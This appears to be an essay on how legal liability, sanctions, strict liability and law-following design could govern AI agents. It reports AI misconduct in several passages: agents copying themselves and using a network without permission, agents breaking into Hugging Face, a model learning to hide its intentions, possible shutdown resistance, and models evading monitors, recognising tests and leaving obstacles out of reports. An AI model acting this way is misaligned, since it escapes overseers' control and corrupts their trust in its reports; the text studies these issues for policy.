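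Dismissal probably doesn't deter most AI agents, but it does stop them from doing further harm. It works better than dismissing a surgeon in one respect, because a developer can stop every copy of a faulty model on its service at once. Kolt warns that switching off an agent that runs something important may be too disruptive, and that some agents may be able to resist. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI told two members of Congress it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Bystanders can't dismiss an agent that harms them, such as someone else's trading agent that wipes out their savings.

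Reputation and licensing constrain a surgeon because her record follows her from one hospital to the next. Both are hard to apply to AI agents, as Arbel and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical household agent that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and the house ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company claims the one that approved the connection.

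Arbel and colleagues say an AI agent has thin identity when its actions can be traced to a human owner. Thick identity requires the agent to last over time and have stable goals of its own, so that a court could reward or punish it. Licensing the companies that provide agents requires only thin identity. The law already requires banks to identify their customers, and a similar rule could tie every agent to a licensed company.

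People could also learn more from a company's reputation than from a surgeon's. Suppose two surgeons each do 200 operations a year, with failure rates of 2 percent and 1 percent. One has four failures and the other has two, a difference that could easily be luck. At the same rates, two AI models that each do 200,000 jobs would have 4,000 and 2,000 failures, which luck could not explain. Kolt cites an argument that AI producers may be very sensitive to reputation and could train their agents to take it into account. But customers can hold a failure against a company only if they notice it.

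### Sanctions and failures of competence

Kolt doubts that damages or prison could deter AI agents, which by default value neither money nor freedom. A developer could make an agent care about its own finances, but the agent might then put them ahead of its client's, a conflict that the law on principals and agents exists largely to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

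Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense knows what they want but prefers something else, so a penalty might change his mind. An AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy may lack competence because the situation is unlike any in its training, and the threat of a penalty would not help it find the right answer. This explanation fits many mistakes by early AI agents, but it fits less well the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were highly competent and did something OpenAI had not authorised. As agents become more capable, incompetence will probably explain fewer of the harms they cause.

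Arbel and colleagues think that sanctions could work even on AI agents that do not care about money for its own sake. An agent needs resources, especially computing power, for almost any goal, so it has a reason to obey the law if it would lose those resources by breaking it. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, and its victims could sue it. They argue that holding only the human owners liable would be like holding Wal-Mart responsible for an employee's killing spree but never the employee. The employee knows his own plans and can easily stop himself, while his managers cannot watch everything he does.

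An algorithmic corporation would still respond to the chance of a penalty as well as its size. If its agents can hide harm from courts, confiscating assets when harm is discovered may teach them to hide it better, much as OpenAI's penalties taught its model to hide its intentions.

The company behind an agent does have money to lose, but only as much as it owns.

### Strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for harm from advanced AI. The claimant would have to prove only the harm and its cause, which would avoid much of the inquiry into whether the developer took enough care. A developer that has to pay for the harm however careful it was will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It knows more about those precautions than a court does,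 and the court does not have to evaluate them.

Strict liability works best when the injured person is a stranger. If a drone flown by an AI agent falls on a pedestrian, a court can award damages without deciding whether the agent flew it sensibly. Strict liability is harder to apply to a client's losses. Anyone who hires an agent to trade shares expects some trades to lose money, and a developer that had to refund every losing trade without sharing in the winning ones would stop offering the service. A court might therefore have to judge the trading after all to decide which losses the client had accepted.

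Even for strangers, strict liability works only if victims can prove the harm and the company can pay for it. Suppose an AI agent runs a city's water treatment plant. Victims might be unable to prove harm if the agent lets through traces of a chemical that nobody tests for, that causes cancer only after 20 years, or whose danger experts dispute. If the agent poisons the whole city in a day, the company might be unable to pay for the harm.

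If nobody traces the harm to the plant, the developer doesn't pay for it. Suppose a precaution costs $200,000 and prevents $600,000 of expected harm. A developer that pays for all the harm will take the precaution. If victims trace only a fifth of the harm, the precaution saves the developer only $120,000, so the developer won't take it. If experts disagree about the chemical, victims still have to prove that it can cause their illness, which was the difficulty in the breast implant cases.

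Delay weakens the incentive too. A company that discounts future costs by 10 percent a year treats a $100 million payment due in 20 years as a cost of about $15 million today. It may also expect to be out of business by then.

The poisoned city raises a different problem because the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the developer is worth $10 billion and its agent has a flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion. Its expected payment is therefore only $10 million, so it will not spend $50 million to fix the flaw.

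Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. If the flaw has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident first, punitive damages of $9.9 billion for that accident would make up the missing $990 million in expected liability. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the right amount would be $990 million, a tenth as much. The court would need experts who understood the agent well enough to tell those two risks apart. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so insurers with their own money at stake would make part of this estimate.

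### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had gone unproved since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof within a day. They ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

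*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) cites the mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. The checking programs could confirm it anyway.

Formal verification has a limit that matters more in court than in mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts also had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could compare it with a statement already in Lean's library, but a court could not do the same because no library contains a precise statement of what a careful agent would do.

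Courts could still use such checks for parts of a dispute. A judge can confirm that an agent's delivery schedule respects the legal limit on drivers' hours without knowing how the agent devised it. Finding out whether a better schedule existed is much harder. But if the claimant's own AI system finds one, the judge only has to compare the two. A claimant might prove in this way that an agent far more capable than any judge had missed a better option. The judge would still have to decide whether a careful agent would have found that option in the time it had.

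At the water plant, a computer can check every dose change against the legal limits before the agent makes it. This could prevent a mass poisoning without depending on a victim to notice anything. The check fails if the limits omit the dangerous chemical or if scientists set them too high, and no quick check can show what a chemical does to people over 20 years.

### Judging the people behind the agent

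A judge may not understand why the agent at the water plant changed a dose, but can understand that the operator switched off an alarm. American agency law already makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for people who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, courts would often review an engineer's conduct instead of the AI agent's reasoning. They would still know less than the engineer, but they have more experience with that problem.

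Kolt warns against making liability depend only on how closely someone controlled the agent, because companies could then avoid liability by supervising less. He would also consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

Arbel and colleagues reply that the responsible person may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful developer may be unable to foresee or monitor what an agent does. If so, the victim of an agent's misconduct has no negligence claim against anyone.

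Developers may also rely on AI systems for evidence that their products are safe. In its safety documents for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that a model helping with AI research could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. An engineer who relied on such results to release a model might have done everything a court could reasonably expect of her. The court would still have to evaluate the AI system's work to find out whether the results were sound.

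Evidence about people also deteriorates. If the cancers appear after 20 years, the engineers may have forgotten why they switched off the alarm, and the company may have deleted the records. And if the agent poisons the city, a court may easily find that the operator was careless but be unable to compensate more than a few of the victims.

### Agents that obey the law without fearing it

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised law students to view the law from the perspective of a bad man who cares only about what the courts will do to him. The deterrence formula describes such a person. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want developers to build agents that obey the law for its own sake and refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work. They also want the law to impose duties directly on the agents. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few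 rules into computer code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions. More capable models could also consult a lawyer in hard cases.

O'Keefe and colleagues present this as a complement to liability, especially where liability is weak. Their main example is government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Human staff may refuse to carry out an unlawful order, but an agency run by what the article calls "AI henchmen" might carry it out.

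A law-following agent at the water plant would obey the limit on a chemical even if nobody could trace an illness to the chemical. It would also obey the limit before anyone fell ill, which matters most when the harm would be too large to compensate. But the law often demands only reasonable care, so an agent trying to obey it must decide what is reasonable when experts disagree about a chemical's dangers. An agent that intends to obey the law can also still make the kind of mistake Kolt describes.

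It is also hard to tell whether an agent really follows the law. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better training may well explain this, but Astra is also better at evading monitors, so part of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that went unnoticed. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. If an agent can recognise a test, a regulator who sees it obey the law in one does not know whether it will do the same at the water plant.
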